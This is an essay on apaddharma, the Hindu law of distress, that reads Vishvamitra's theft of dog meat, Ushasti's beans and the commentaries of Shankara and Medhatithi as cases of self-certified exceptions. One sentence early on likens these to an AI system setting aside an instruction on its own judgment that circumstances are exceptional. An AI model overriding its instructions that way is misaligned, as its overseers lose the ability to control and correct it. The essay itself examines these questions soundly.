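# Who may declare an emergency: self-certified exceptions in Hindu ethics and in AI systems

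## Distress rules in Hindu law and the question they leave open

Apaddharma, from the Sanskrit apad (distress or emergency) and dharma (right conduct), is the part of Hindu law and ethics that deals with people who cannot live by the ordinary rules. It covers acts that would be wrong at any other time. For example, a priest may take up arms to save his life, and a king in trouble may tax his subjects more heavily. The rules cover in detail what a person in distress may do, but contain very little about how anyone can know that the distress is real.

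*Dharma, Disorder and the Political in Ancient India* (Bowles, 2007) opens with a case from the Sanskrit epic the Mahabharata. King Vichitravirya dies young and childless. His mother, Satyavati, asks his half-brother Bhishma to father sons with the king's two widows, and tells him to look to apaddharma, the rules for times of distress (1.97.21). Bhishma refuses because he has sworn celibacy, but he does not dispute that there is an emergency. He advises her to invite a virtuous Brahmin instead, and her eldest son, the sage Vyasa, fathers the sons. The family appeals to distress again a generation later, and without these two appeals neither of the clans that fight the epic's great war would exist.

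### Dharma and the four classes

Dharma includes law, duty, ritual and morals, and no single English word covers it. In the law books, much of it is specific to a person's class and stage of life. The four classes, or varnas, are, from highest to lowest, Brahmin, Kshatriya, Vaishya and Shudra. Each has its own livelihoods. A Brahmin earns his living by teaching the Veda (the oldest Hindu scripture), officiating at other people's sacrifices and accepting gifts. A Kshatriya rules and fights, a Vaishya farms, herds and trades, and a Shudra serves the three classes above him. The people whom the texts call Chandalas are outside and below all four classes.

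The law of distress mostly concerns the duties of particular classes, not those that fall on everyone, such as truthfulness and not doing harm. Its typical transgressor is a man who does the work of another class. He is usually a Brahmin because, as Bowles notes, Brahmin men wrote these books largely for Brahmin men. The writers believed that the separation of the classes held the social world together, and they saw a danger that a Brahmin who traded for long enough might become indistinguishable from a trader. Manu, the legendary figure to whom the best-known law book is attributed, holds that it is better to do one's own duty badly than to do someone else's (10.97), but he lets people do someone else's when they have no other way to live. Bowles calls it a paradox that the writers loosened the separation of the classes in order to preserve it.

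### The texts

The oldest rules are in the dharmasutras, terse prose manuals attributed to Gautama, Apastamba, Baudhayana and Vasishtha. Scholars disagree about their dates. P. V. Kane, who wrote a multi-volume history of this literature, placed them between about 600 and 100 BCE, while Patrick Olivelle, a later translator, dates them from the early third century BCE to around 50 CE. Manu's law book is in verse and is later than most of them; scholars commonly date it between 200 BCE and 200 CE. The Arthashastra, a manual of statecraft that tradition credits to a royal minister named Kautilya, is harder to date, and estimates range from the fourth century BCE to the third century CE. The Mahabharata was composed over several centuries, usually estimated as about 400 BCE to 400 CE.

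Gautama already gathers his rules for hard times into one chapter, but he does not use the word apaddharma. Bowles does not find this compound in the dharmasutras or the Arthashastra, and thinks it probably first appears in Manu and the Mahabharata. He links the new term to the rising prestige of the word dharma. By then, anyone defending a way of acting had to show that it was dharma, and people could use the new compound to do this for conduct that looked like the opposite of dharma.

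The epic's main treatment is the Apaddharmaparvan, the "book on conduct in times of distress", chapters 129 to 167 of Book 12 in the critical edition, which scholars at Pune established from the manuscripts. Ganguli's older English translation numbers the chapters differently, and its sections 141 and 142 of Book 12 are 12.139 and 12.140 in the critical edition. Bhishma, now very old and dying on a bed of arrows after the war, is again the speaker. He addresses Yudhishthira, the eldest of the five Pandava brothers, who has won the throne and can hardly bear the losses it took to win it.

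The thirty-nine chapters are a collection of separate pieces, not a code. Bowles counts twenty-seven, among them political advice, animal fables, a discussion of penance and a dialogue between a starving sage and a man who cooks dogs. Most of the early pieces concern a king in trouble. One relaxes the limits on what he may do and the next restores them. Bowles argues that whoever compiled the collection arranged these contrasts deliberately, while an older school of scholars saw careless accumulation. On either view, it would be a mistake to treat any one chapter as the epic's position on emergencies.

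### What makes an act apaddharma

Moitra (2021), in *The Early History of Āpaddharma*, gives the clearest definition. Apaddharma has three attributes:

- There is a crisis, an adversity or an unforeseen emergency.
- There is a transgression, an act that violates a prescribed norm.
- The act has legitimate status, because authoritative texts such as Manu and the Mahabharata accept it as a lawful course.

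Each attribute is necessary. A man who keeps every rule during a famine has not practised apaddharma, and a man who breaks the same rules in a good year has committed adharma (the opposite of dharma), which Moitra also translates as "sin". A Brahmin may carry the same weapon or sell the same goods in a good year or a bad one, and the crisis alone determines whether he has sinned or done right.

A disputed case therefore depends mostly on the first attribute, whether there was a crisis. It is usually plain whether someone broke a rule, and a learned person can look up whether the texts accept that kind of act in distress. But whether there was a crisis depends on the facts at a particular moment, and the person with the most to gain from the answer is often the one best placed to give it. If he decides that there is a crisis and acts on that decision, he makes a self-certified exception, in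 which the person who departs from a rule also decides that the conditions for departing are met. An AI system makes the same kind of exception when it sets aside an instruction based on its own judgment that the circumstances are exceptional.

Moitra compares apaddharma to the exceptions and immunities of modern law, but warns that the comparison is simple. The fit is loose, because an immunity can spare a person punishment for an act that remains wrong, whereas calling an act dharma means calling it right. Accepting a false claim of distress is therefore worse under apaddharma, since it endorses a wrong act as right instead of only letting the offender off.

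Moitra also suspects a Buddhist contribution to the idea. The word apad carries an old sense of falling, and in the Buddhist monastic code the related word apatti means an offence. Rules in that code end by stating that there is no offence if the monk did not know, did not consent, was out of his mind, was in severe pain or was a beginner. The influence remains a conjecture because it rests on similar words and ideas, and no text shows the borrowing. There is firmer evidence of a difference in procedure. In the monastic stories the Buddha questions the monk about the circumstances before he pronounces on the case, whereas Gautama's chapter on distress contains no such step.

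### The missing definition of distress

Bowles finds that the law books barely define distress. The dharmasutras give only what he calls a "subjective" criterion: a person is in distress when he has lost the ability to follow his prescribed livelihood. The later law books mostly add nothing to this. Bowles calls the criterion subjective because it starts from the individual who can no longer do his work, and does not describe the drought, war or illness that stopped him. He does not mean that distress is whatever a person feels it to be. Drought, the most obvious public calamity in an agricultural country, appears only once in the dharmasutras, as a punishment that befalls kingdoms where ignorant men eat food meant for the learned. The Arthashastra, which was written for kings, does catalogue calamities.

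The livelihood test can be checked to some extent, since neighbours can often tell whether a Brahmin has any pupils left. But Bowles's paraphrase of the rule covers conditions that make a person's proper work "very difficult or impossible", which is a wide range. The legal historian Robert Lingat, whom Bowles cites, widened it further by taking apad to include not only famines and disasters but also the hard times that recur often in the present degenerate age of the world. If Lingat is right, distress is close to a normal condition, and the exception could apply almost as often as the rule. Bowles allows that Lingat may be right. The sutras were memory aids, and a teacher could have supplied the explanation aloud, but no one can now recover what he told his pupils.

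The main passages on distress, including Manu's (10.81 onward), also do not separate a calamity that strikes a whole kingdom from one that strikes a single household, and this gap matters as much for the question of who judges. Thousands of people can confirm a man's claim of distress when the rains fail, but if another man's patrons desert him or his savings run out, others may have little besides his word to go on. The same permission covers both men, and these passages do not require more proof from the second.

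This looseness seems to have caused trouble. Manu adds the phrase "even in a time of distress" to several prohibitions, including the rule that a Brahmin must not commit violence that the Veda does not sanction (5.43). Similar rules in the dharmasutras lack the phrase. Bowles infers from this difference in wording that people had grown lax, and that the idea of apaddharma had itself made this possible. The phrase may be partly for emphasis, but Manu also warns against slipping from the ordinary rules when there is no distress (12.70), which would have little point unless some people were doing it.

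In the Mahabharata, honest people disagree sharply about what counts as distress. After the war Yudhishthira tells his brothers that their victory is an apad, a calamity brought on by their own greed, and that he means to give up the throne and live in the forest (12.7). His brother Bhima replies that a king may renounce the world only in a time of distress, when he is old or his enemies have cheated him, and that this is no such time (12.10). Draupadi, the wife of the five brothers, goes further and says that Yudhishthira, having won the whole earth, is about to bring distress on himself by leaving it (12.14). They do not dispute the facts of the war. Bhima at least names conditions that someone else could check.

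### Yudhishthira's two ways of going wrong

The sharpest statement of the problem comes earlier, in Book 5, before the fighting starts. Sanjaya, envoy of the rival court, has appealed to dharma to talk Yudhishthira out of war. Yudhishthira agrees that dharma is the highest of works, but asks Sanjaya not to blame him before finding out whether he is practising dharma or adharma (5.28.1). He adds that adharma can take on the forms of dharma, that dharma can look entirely like adharma, and that the learned tell them apart by intelligence (5.28.2). He then applies this to times of distress.

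Verse 5.28.4 is difficult. Enjoy Learning Sanskrit's *mahābhārataḥ* prints the Sanskrit with each word separated. Translated closely, the verse says that a man who has lost his ordinary condition should seek the means to carry out his work, and that the man in his ordinary condition and the man in distress are both blameworthy. Yudhishthira does not explain what either man did. Distress alone can hardly be the second man's fault, since the first half of the verse advises him to look for other means. The verse makes sense as a whole if each man is to blame when he acts as though he were in the other's position, the first by using the rules of distress and the second by refusing to adapt.

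Modern renderings for general readers only partly support the two-sided reading. The summary in Vedapath's *Udyoga-parva Adhyāya 28* includes the first half, blaming those who live in ordinary conditions but behave as if in crisis. The English version at Enjoy Learning Sanskrit instead blames the man who has lost his ordinary condition and acts, which condemns him for following the advice in the previous line. The two-sided reading is tentative because it rests on how the argument develops.

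If it is right, a cautious person cannot avoid all fault by never claiming an exception. Yudhishthira says that a man who clings to the ordinary rules when they no longer fit is as open to blame as one who claims an exception falsely. Distress then creates something closer to an obligation than a permission, and whoever judges it can err in either direction. The next verse mentions the penance ordained for Brahmins who do not want to lose their standing, so even a justified departure from the rules may call for penance.

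Yudhishthira states the problem more clearly than anyone else in the epic, but he does not decide his own case, in which he has a kingdom to gain. He asks Krishna, his kinsman and ally, to declare whether he would be free of blame if he gave up his claim, or would be abandoning his own dharma if he fought (5.28.10). Krishna is hardly neutral, but Yudhishthira says that Krishna wishes both sides well and knows how to decide what to do, and that he himself will not go against Krishna's word (5.28.14).

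The Sanskrit texts give at least five answers to the question of who should judge. The first is that the sufferer must, since he will die if the answer is wrong. The second is that only a person whose learning and self-discipline have trained his judgment may rely on it. The third is that those who write the rule decide in advance what counts as an emergency and which acts it permits. The fourth is that the learned decide, either as an assembly or through the settled custom of good people. The fifth is that the person acts first and is judged afterwards, in penance, in the return to ordinary life or in punishment.

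## The starving person as judge: Vishvamitra and Ushasti

The case for letting a starving person decide whether to eat forbidden food is that he has little time to consult anyone, and he knows better than anyone else how weak he is and how hard he has looked for other food. If he eats when he should not have, he can do penance and return to the rules, whereas wrongly refusing the food would kill him. The Mahabharata develops this argument in chapter 139 of Book 12, where the sage Vishvamitra argues with a Chandala over the haunch of a dead dog.

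Bhishma tells the story to answer Yudhishthira, who has asked how a Brahmin should live when the rains fail, robbers control the necessities of life and he cannot bring himself to abandon his children. Bhishma begins with the king, on whose conduct he thinks both rain and public safety depend. He then says that a person caught in such a time should stay alive by what Bowles translates as "the power of discriminating judgement" (12.139.11). Bowles points out that this opening treats the Brahmin as innocent, because he did not cause the drought and it forces him into conduct he would not otherwise choose.

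### The famine and the decision to steal

The drought comes at the turn of two ages of the world and lasts twelve years. In Ganguli's translation, *Mahabharata (English)*, rivers shrink to narrow streams, farmers give up their fields and cattle, shops close, and people force the old out of their houses. Some of the hungry eat one another. The famine also removes nearly everyone who might judge a claim of distress. Brahmins stop reciting the Veda and begin to die, the towns empty, and the sages leave their hermitages and sacred fires to look for food. A sufferer required to consult the learned would often starve.

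Vishvamitra has left his wife and son in shelter and is wandering alone. He reaches a forest hamlet of Chandala hunters, where dog skins and heaps of animal bones lie on the ground. He begs for meat, rice, fruit or roots, but nobody gives him any, and he collapses. He then sees the flesh of a freshly killed dog in one of the huts. He reasons that he has no other way to stay alive, and that in distress even an eminent man may steal, from a low person if possible, otherwise from an equal, and from a superior only if there is neither. The dog's owner is a low person in this ranking, so Vishvamitra concludes that there is no fault in the theft (12.139.36-39).

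This is a plain case of a self-certified exception. Vishvamitra decides for himself that he will die without the meat and that dharma allows a dying man to steal it. He has at least tested the first claim, because he begged openly and the whole hamlet could confirm that he got nothing, but he has not put the second to anyone. He does not ask whether the owner, who is living through the same drought, needs the meat himself. His order of victims goes by rank, regardless of who is hungry. Then he waits for everyone to fall asleep, which suggests that he did not expect the owner to agree.

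### The debate in the hut

The owner is awake and threatens to kill the intruder. When Vishvamitra gives his name, the man gets up in tears, joins his palms and asks what a Brahmin wants there at night. Vishvamitra tells him the truth. He also says that hunger has destroyed his Vedic learning, that he has lost his senses and that he knows the act is sinful. A few lines later, in Ganguli's version, he wants to eat the meat "with the full exercise of my understanding". He can hardly be right both times. This contradiction is a serious problem for anyone who wants the sufferer to judge, because the hunger that gives him a claim to decide also impairs his judgment. A defender could reply that a man needs little learning to know he is about to die. But Vishvamitra also claims to judge the dharma of the case, which would require the learning he says he has lost.

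Vishvamitra mainly argues that he has no other means of living. The Chandala tells him to find some. He says that a dog is the lowest of animals and the haunch its lowest part, so Vishvamitra would be throwing away the power he has built up through years of austerity because he wants meat (12.139.53-56). Vishvamitra replies that he has gone a long time without food, has no money and can no longer walk. He has much the stronger case on the facts, because the Chandala keeps urging him to seek other alms but never names anyone who would give them, and never denies that Vishvamitra is starving.

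He then argues that life has to come first because only a living man can practise dharma. A dying man should therefore save himself by whatever means he has and remove the fault afterwards through austerities and knowledge (12.139.59-63). The Chandala answers that some men die rather than eat unclean food, and gain their reward by conquering hunger. Vishvamitra thinks of dharma as something a person builds up over a lifetime, which an early death cuts short, while the Chandala thinks that refusing the meat and dying would itself be an act of dharma, perhaps a great one.

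Taken alone, Vishvamitra's argument seems to excuse almost any crime that saves the criminal's life, since he then has time to atone for it. Late in the debate, Vishvamitra adds some limits. He says that eating forbidden food is no sin when life is in danger, and that it is a small matter when it involves no killing or deception and will bring only a mild rebuke. Bowles notes that Vishvamitra uses a technical term here, apavada, which means an exception to a general rule. These conditions make his position far more defensible than his earlier talk of using any means, but his claim that there was no deception is weak, because he had just crept into a hut at night.

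He does worse in the argument about authority. The Chandala cites the law texts, which allow Brahmins and Kshatriyas to eat only five kinds of five-nailed animal (12.139.66). Bowles lists them as hares, porcupines, hedgehogs, monitor lizards and tortoises. Vishvamitra answers that the sage Agastya ate the demon Vatapi when he was starving. He adds that authority on dharma lies with the shishtas, people both learned in the Veda and disciplined in conduct, and that he is following their example. Enjoy Learning Sanskrit prints the verse (12.139.69), in which he also says he considers the dog's haunch better than ritually pure food.

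The Chandala accuses him of arguing deceptively and says that Agastya's case was different (12.139.70-72). In Book 3 of the epic, Ilvala used to turn his brother, the demon Vatapi, into meat, serve him to Brahmins and then call him back to life, which burst the guests open. When Agastya came with some kings to ask for money, Ilvala served them Vatapi's meat. Agastya ate it and digested Vatapi before Ilvala could call him back. He ate because a guest must accept what his host offers and because he wanted to save the kings, not because he was hungry. Bowles agrees with the Chandala that the precedent fails, although he allows that Vishvamitra might have meant only that a sage may do unusual things in a crisis.

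Vishvamitra's failed precedent is some of the best evidence in the chapter against leaving the sufferer to judge alone. A learned man can find a precedent for most things, and when he is hungry he has a motive to remember it in a way that suits him. Vishvamitra's error is discovered only because he has to give his reasons to someone who knows the story.

The Chandala also returns several times to the charge of greed. Bowles sees this as a tension in the whole idea of apaddharma, which he places "on the hazy line between desire and necessity". Vishvamitra gives some grounds for the charge when he says that the dog meat contains all six flavours, since someone eating only to stay alive has no need to praise the taste. Some of his other arguments would excuse him even without a famine. In Ganguli's version, he says that a sage cannot do anything sinful, that dogs and deer are much the same,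 and that the rule against drinking liquor is only words.

The Chandala replies that if this is the reason for eating, then neither the Veda nor any other dharma is Vishvamitra's authority, and that he therefore sees no fault in eating what nobody should eat, just as Vishvamitra has put it (12.139.85 in Enjoy Learning Sanskrit). The last part is surely ironic, since he accepts the conclusion only for a moment, to show how much it would permit.

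Just before this, Vishvamitra asks the Chandala whether it is better to die or to eat the meat and cleanse himself later. Bowles finds that the Chandala never concedes, and the rest of his speech supports that reading, though his first words can sound like a concession. Ganguli translates them as "one's own self is the best judge" of the duties of one's class or family (12.139.83), which would give Vishvamitra the principle he needs. But the Chandala goes on to say that Vishvamitra knows himself which act is sinful, and that a man who accepts dog meat as food will abstain from nothing. A modern retelling, Open's *The Survival of the Learned*, translates the opening words as "The atman is the witness to everything that is done in this world" (the atman is the self). This fits the rest of the speech better, because a witness knows what happened but does not decide whether it was right. It also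 makes the remark an appeal to Vishvamitra's conscience. The Chandala grants that Vishvamitra knows his own case best, and still tells him that he is about to do wrong.

Vishvamitra's bluntest argument is that the Chandala has no authority in matters of dharma, and that cows go on drinking however much the frogs croak (12.139.78). The Sanskrit word for authority here, adhikara, usually means a person's right to perform a rite or an act of dharma. Bowles explains that in this line of Brahmin thought, a Chandala is so far outside the system that he cannot even commit an offence within it. But the retort does not answer the Chandala's objections. The list of edible animals is still correct, and Agastya was still not starving. Vishvamitra is also inconsistent, since he has already asked this man for permission to eat and will soon ask him, as a friend, to rescue him from his distress.

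Just before this, Vishvamitra gives his basis for deciding, which is that he is satisfied with his own view of the matter (12.139.76). Bowles connects the word for "satisfied" with self-satisfaction, which Manu counts among the sources of dharma. Vishvamitra allows that he may be mistaken, but says that even then, eating like a Chandala will not turn him into one. This is a careful position, because he is comparing the consequences of two possible errors and thinks he can survive the error of eating.

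The Chandala is not an impartial reviewer, because the meat is his own food in a famine and he believes that if he gives it to a Brahmin, both of them will suffer for it in the next world. He refuses to hand it over or to let anyone take it, although earlier in the debate he told Vishvamitra to take it if he liked. In the end he falls silent and Vishvamitra carries the haunch away, as he had decided to do before the debate began. The debate brought out Vishvamitra's reasons and showed that several were bad, but it could not have stopped him.

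### The rain and Bhishma's verdict

The versions differ about what happens next. In Ganguli's, Vishvamitra takes the meat into the forest to eat with his wife, but first offers it to the gods as a sacrifice. He lights a fire with the proper rites, cooks the dog, divides it into the portions scripture requires and calls the gods to receive them, beginning with Indra, the god of rain. Meanwhile, Indra sends a downpour and the plants grow again. Vishvamitra finishes the rites, eats the meat, and over a long time burns away his sins through austerities and reaches the highest ascetic success. Open's retelling has no cooking or offering. The rain comes as Vishvamitra returns to the forest, and according to a remark in brackets, he did not have to eat the meat.

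Bowles reads the rain as the "ultimate sanction" of Vishvamitra's understanding of dharma. The best support for this reading is in Ganguli's version, where Vishvamitra offers the meat to Indra by name and Indra answers with rain. If a god will accept dog meat from a starving sage, the meat can hardly defile the sage as badly as the Chandala feared. But Indra may instead be rewarding the sacrifice itself, since everyone had stopped sacrificing during the drought and Vishvamitra is the first person in the story to start again. In that case, the rain has little to do with whether he was right to steal.

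Open's shorter version lacks even that link, and the rain just comes at the right moment. Bowles notes that droughts in this literature usually last twelve years, so this one was due to end. If Vishvamitra never had to eat, the rain made the act he had spent the night defending unnecessary, so it would be an odd sign of approval.

In each version, Vishvamitra could not have known that rain was coming. Whether he judged well depends on what he knew when he took the meat. He had begged and found nobody who would feed him, and he could not walk. On that evidence, his judgment that he would die was reasonable, and it would have been just as reasonable if the drought had lasted another year. If he had lied about his hunger, the rain would not have made the lie true. The rain is at most evidence that the act turned out well. The ending also leaves him with sins to burn away, so it does not completely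 vindicate him.

Bhishma draws two lessons from the story. The first is that a person should use his intelligence to stay alive, because a living man can gain merit and good fortune. This supports letting the sufferer judge. The second is narrower. In Ganguli's translation, a person "of cleansed soul and possessed of learning" should rely on his own intelligence to tell dharma from its opposite. Bhishma thus bases the right to judge on learning and discipline, not on hunger. Vishvamitra is starving, learned and disciplined, so the story cannot show what Bhishma would have said about a starving farmer. Yudhishthira is appalled by the whole lesson.

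### Ushasti's beans and water

In a much shorter story from one of the oldest Upanishads (the philosophical texts attached to the Veda), Ushasti Chakrayana faces the same problem but seems to need no argument. Hail has destroyed the crops in the Kuru country, and Ushasti, a learned priest, is living in misery in a strange village with his very young wife. He sees a man eating beans and begs for some. The man says he has only the ones on his plate, which his eating has already made unclean for anyone else. Ushasti asks for those and gets them.

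When the man then offers him water, Ushasti refuses because he would be drinking another man's leavings. The man asks whether the beans were not leavings too. In Jha's (1942) translation, *Chandogya Upanishad (Shankara Bhashya)*, Ushasti replies that he would not live without eating the beans, but that he can get water wherever he likes (Chandogya Upanishad 1.10.4). An older translation, *Khandogya-Upanishad*, has him say that drinking the water "would be mere pleasure". The test is whether he has an alternative in Jha's wording and whether he needs the thing or only wants it in the older wording, but his decision is the same under both.

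His refusal helps an onlooker check his claim of need. Someone using hunger as a pretext would probably have taken the water too. Ushasti breaks the rule for the beans and keeps it for the water, in the same minute and with the same man, and explains the difference in one sentence. Vishvamitra talks for much longer and never draws as clear a distinction.

The two cases also differ in who bears the loss. The man with the beans gives them willingly, and Ushasti risks only his own purity. Vishvamitra takes food that its owner has refused to give him. The reasons for trusting a sufferer's judgment are that he knows his own condition and will bear the result himself. These reasons are strongest in a case like Ushasti's. They are much weaker when someone else loses his food, because the sufferer has no special knowledge of how hungry the other man is.

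Ushasti gives the rest of the beans to his wife, who has already eaten and puts them aside. The next morning he says that if he could get a little food, he could earn some money, because a nearby king is about to hold a sacrifice and would appoint him to the priestly offices. His wife brings out the beans, now stale and twice left over, and he eats them and goes. This second meal is harder to justify than the first, because he no longer says he will die without food and talks instead about recovering enough strength to work. But he is trying to end the emergency, and if he stays too weak to reach the king, he will need other people's leftovers again.

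### How Shankara makes the water into a limit

Shankara, a philosopher of about the eighth century CE whose commentaries shaped the most influential school of Vedanta, considered Ushasti's refusal of the water very important. In his commentary on the Upanishad, which Jha also translates, he writes that a man known for learning and righteousness, who can do good to himself and others, does not sin if he eats forbidden food to save his life. He does sin if he uses discreditable means when unobjectionable ones are available, and if he does so out of arrogance about his learning, he falls into hell. The Upanishad describes Ushasti as a man in a deplorable condition, which Shankara takes as a sign that the permission depends on that condition.

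He returns to the story in his commentary on the Brahma Sutras, a collection of very short statements that systematises the teaching of the Upanishads. There he is discussing a separate claim, made in two Upanishads, that for a person who knows the truth about prana, the vital breath, there is nothing that is not food. An imagined opponent reads this literally, as an injunction that frees such a person from all food rules. The opponent argues that special rules often override general ones. For instance, scripture forbids harming living creatures but commands the killing of a sacrificial animal.

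In Thibaut's translation, in *Brahma Sutras (Shankaracharya)*, Shankara first replies that the passage contains no word of command, so it cannot create an exception to anything. It also follows a statement that everything, even dogs, is food for the breath, and a human body cannot eat all of that. Shankara concludes that the passage praises the knowledge of prana and does not set a rule about what to eat. He then turns to the sutra itself (3.4.28), which permits food of every kind when life is in danger (Thibaut adds "only" in brackets), because scripture shows this. That scripture is the story of Ushasti. His eating the beans shows that a person may eat unlawful food to preserve his life, and his refusing the water shows that even a man of knowledge may not do so in normal circumstances.

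Read this way, the story limits the permission in two respects. Life must be in danger, which is a far narrower test than the general one in the law books, where a man is in distress once he can no longer follow his livelihood. The permission also covers only what meets the danger, so a man who may eat the beans still may not drink the water. Ramanuja, in *Vedanta Sutras*, reads the same sutra the same way. Their agreement is more telling because he led a rival school of Vedanta and disagreed with Shankara about a great deal.

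Shankara and Ramanuja both apply the limit to people with special knowledge as well. The imagined opponent wanted to exempt them, which resembles Vishvamitra's claim that a sage cannot sin. On a later sutra (3.4.30), Ramanuja says that those who know Brahman, the ultimate reality, face the same restriction as everyone else. Shankara, commenting on the same sutra in Thibaut's *The Vedanta Sutras of Badarayana, Commentary by Sankara*, says that in case of need, both he who knows and he who does not may eat any food. This supports an exception for any starving person better than anything Bhishma says, because the permission does not depend on whether he has studied.

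In the same comment, Shankara quotes three texts that still forbid unlawful food, all of them about liquor. One tells a Brahmin to give it up permanently, and another prescribes pouring boiling liquor down the throat of a Brahmin who drinks. Vishvamitra had dismissed the ban on liquor as mere words to make the dog meat look harmless. Shankara can let a starving man eat without weakening that ban.

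Both commentators leave the decision to the sufferer. Ushasti consults nobody before he eats, and Shankara does not suggest that he should have. The limit adds a standard that other people can apply to him. They may not be able to tell how close he was to death, but they can ask whether he had clean food within reach and whether he stopped when the need ended. They cannot judge whether he acted from arrogance, since only he knows why he ate.

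### Manu's list of starving sages

The *Manusmriti* gives the permission in its most general form. Someone who is in danger of losing his life and accepts food from any person whatsoever is no more tainted by sin than the sky is by mud (10.104). Medhatithi, an early commentator, read the verse more narrowly. In Jha's translation, *Manusmriti with the Commentary of Medhatithi* (1920), he says that the verse permits food that a low owner has defiled and that the rest is only declamation, so the comparison with the sky adds nothing to what a starving man may do.

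Manu then gives four examples. Ajigarta, suffering from hunger, set out to kill his own son. Vamadeva wanted to eat dog's flesh to save his life. Bharadvaja, starving with his sons in a lonely forest, accepted many cows from a carpenter. Medhatithi explains, in Jha's translation, that this was an offence because a carpenter was not a fit person to take gifts from. The last example is Vishvamitra and his haunch of dog (10.105-108). Medhatithi thinks this case extends the permission, so that a person in distress may eat food with any kind of defect, because the meat was unclean by its nature as well as through its owner.

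In the *Manusmriti*, however, Vishvamitra receives the haunch from the Chandala's hands. This version omits the break-in, the argument and the refusal, which are the hardest part of the epic's story, and makes him look much more like Ushasti, who asked for food and got it. It is evidence that a starving sage may eat dog, but not that he may take it from a man who has refused.

Ajigarta's case is the most troubling, because Manu declares him untainted on the ground that he was only seeking a remedy against hunger. If that is enough, a starving man may decide for himself that his need outweighs his child's life. Vishvamitra's conditions would rule out the killing, since he excused forbidden food only where nobody was killed. Shankara's rule permits unlawful food but does not address murder. Manu does not explain how widely the example applies, and he says only that Ajigarta approached his son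 to kill him.

The verse about the sky and the mud applies to anyone in danger of death, but most of Manu's examples are men whose judgment a reader would already respect. He describes Vamadeva and Vishvamitra as knowing right from wrong and Bharadvaja as a great ascetic, but he says only that Ajigarta was hungry.

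## The view that only the trained may trust their own judgment

Bhishma's second lesson from the dog-meat story is that a person with learning and a disciplined character may rely on his own judgment. A starving man knows how badly he needs food, but he may not know which rules he can set aside or how far. On this view, people learn that through years of study and self-restraint, and only someone with such training may decide his own case. Hindu law already allowed for the idea, because it counts a person's own satisfaction that an act is right among the sources of dharma.

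### Self-satisfaction as the last source of dharma

Manu lists the sources of dharma in verse 2.6 and repeats the list in 2.12. The Veda comes first, followed by the tradition that people versed in the Veda remember and hand down, which includes the law texts, and then the practice of good people. The last source is atmatushti, one's own satisfaction. The law books explain it very little, and modern scholars disagree about whether it is closer to conscience or to personal preference.

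Manu's wording in 2.6 leaves open whose satisfaction he means. The Sanskrit mentions the practice "of the good" and then only the satisfaction "of oneself". Jha translates the phrase as "their self-satisfaction", which limits it to the good and learned men just mentioned. Without that limit, a thief who felt comfortable about stealing could offer his comfort as evidence of dharma.

Medhatithi's commentary supports the narrower reading. He imagines an objector who thinks the verse is superfluous because anyone can work out why these sources have authority. The objector says that the practice of people learned in the Veda is authoritative because it is based on the Veda. Wrong practice generally comes from visible causes such as greed, and unlearned people easily make mistakes. The objector says the same is true of self-satisfaction. Medhatithi answers that the verse is for people who cannot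 work this out for themselves, but he does not dispute the reasoning. A person's satisfaction therefore counts only if he is learned and it does not come from greed.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on self-satisfaction in an emergency. The objector describes authoritative practice as what learned people do for the sake of invisible results, such as heaven. A starving man who eats is seeking a visible result. Vishvamitra could reply that he wants to live so that he can go on practising dharma, which would make the meal a means to an invisible result. But a learned man who is merely greedy could give the same reply, so it does not help anyone tell the two apart.

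Medhatithi's definition of dharma helps to explain why training matters so much. He defines dharma as what a man should do for his own welfare where perception and ordinary reasoning cannot show him that it is good. A farmer can tell from the harvest whether he has farmed well, but nobody can observe whether a sacrifice leads to heaven. Likewise, someone who misjudges an exception cannot discover his mistake from its results. He can learn only from the texts and from people who know them. Other people cannot check his judgment by its results either.

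A person could follow his own satisfaction without breaking any rule when the texts approve more than one choice. Medhatithi notes in his commentary that the Veda sometimes gives contradictory instructions. For instance, one passage prefers pouring libations after sunrise and another prefers pouring them before it. Since both passages have equal authority, a person may do either. If atmatushti is a matter of personal preference, it would fit naturally here, but it would not help someone who wants to do what the texts forbid.

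Kumarila, a philosopher of about the seventh century CE who defended the authority of the Veda, also trusted the inclinations of people steeped in it. The best argument for such trust is that a person who has studied and obeyed a set of rules since childhood will feel uneasy about acts that break them, even before he can say which rule an act breaks. His satisfaction with an act is then indirect evidence of what the Veda requires. Similarly, a fluent speaker of a language can hear that a sentence is wrong without being able to state the grammar.

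Kumarila did not extend this trust to every kind of training. *Kumārila on How to Denounce Buddhism as a Heresy* (Yoshimizu 2022) places Kumarila's discussion of good custom and self-satisfaction within his case against the Buddhists. Medhatithi's objector complains that Buddhists and other groups outside the Vedic tradition base their rules on the direct insight of gifted individuals, and quotes a claim to see the good and bad conditions of monks "with my divine eyes". He gives such rules no authority because the people who made them reject and contradict the Veda. On this view, a Buddhist monk's sense of what is right would not count, even if he had studied as long as any Brahmin and lived more strictly.

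### Satisfaction and private conscience

"Conscience" is a tempting translation of atmatushti, and the historian of Hindu law Donald Davis connects the two. When a colleague asked a scholars' mailing list for work on conscience or anything like it in premodern India, Davis (2022), in *'conscience'*, recommended two of his own papers, "On Atmatushti as a Source of Dharma" (2007) and "Conscience is Tradition: Classical Hindu Law and the Ethics of Conservatism". The second title equates conscience with tradition, which is close to the opposite of what most modern readers mean by the word.

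In the modern view, everyone has a conscience, whatever their education, and people admire it most when it defies an authority. A conscientious objector does not have to show that he has studied military law. In Medhatithi's account, a person's satisfaction has authority because the tradition has formed it, so it can hardly have authority against the tradition. On this account, an untrained man's strong feeling that a rule is unjust is not evidence about dharma.

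A person trained to follow rules can still use judgment. *Rules and ethics* (Manchester University Press), the collection that includes "Conscience is Tradition", argues that detailed moral rules can be an integral part of a rounded ethical self. For example, someone who has kept strict food rules all his life has had to notice what he eats, who cooked it and how hungry he is. He may be better prepared than other people to judge when he has to break those rules, because he knows what he is giving up.

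Some modern orthodox writing leaves even less room for private judgment. *Sastra or Conscience?*, a chapter of the book *Hindu Dharma*, says that people know dharma through the law texts just as they see form with their eyes and hear sound with their ears. It says the writers of these texts can be trusted because they had no trace of self-interest and thought only of the happiness of all creatures. If that is true, it is a good reason to prefer a text to the judgment of a hungry man, who has an obvious interest in the answer. But the writers on the law of distress were largely Brahmin men writing about what Brahmin men could do.

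### Vishvamitra's satisfaction and the power of discernment

Bowles reads Vishvamitra's words "I am satisfied" (12.139.76) as an appeal to the last source in Manu's list, which Vishvamitra expects to settle the matter. Bowles adds that this source implicitly belongs to a person learned in the Veda, as Vishvamitra is. The order of the debate gives this reading some support. The Chandala cites the law texts, Vishvamitra answers with the practice of the learned, and when his example of Agastya fails, he falls back on his own satisfaction, which comes last in Manu's list.

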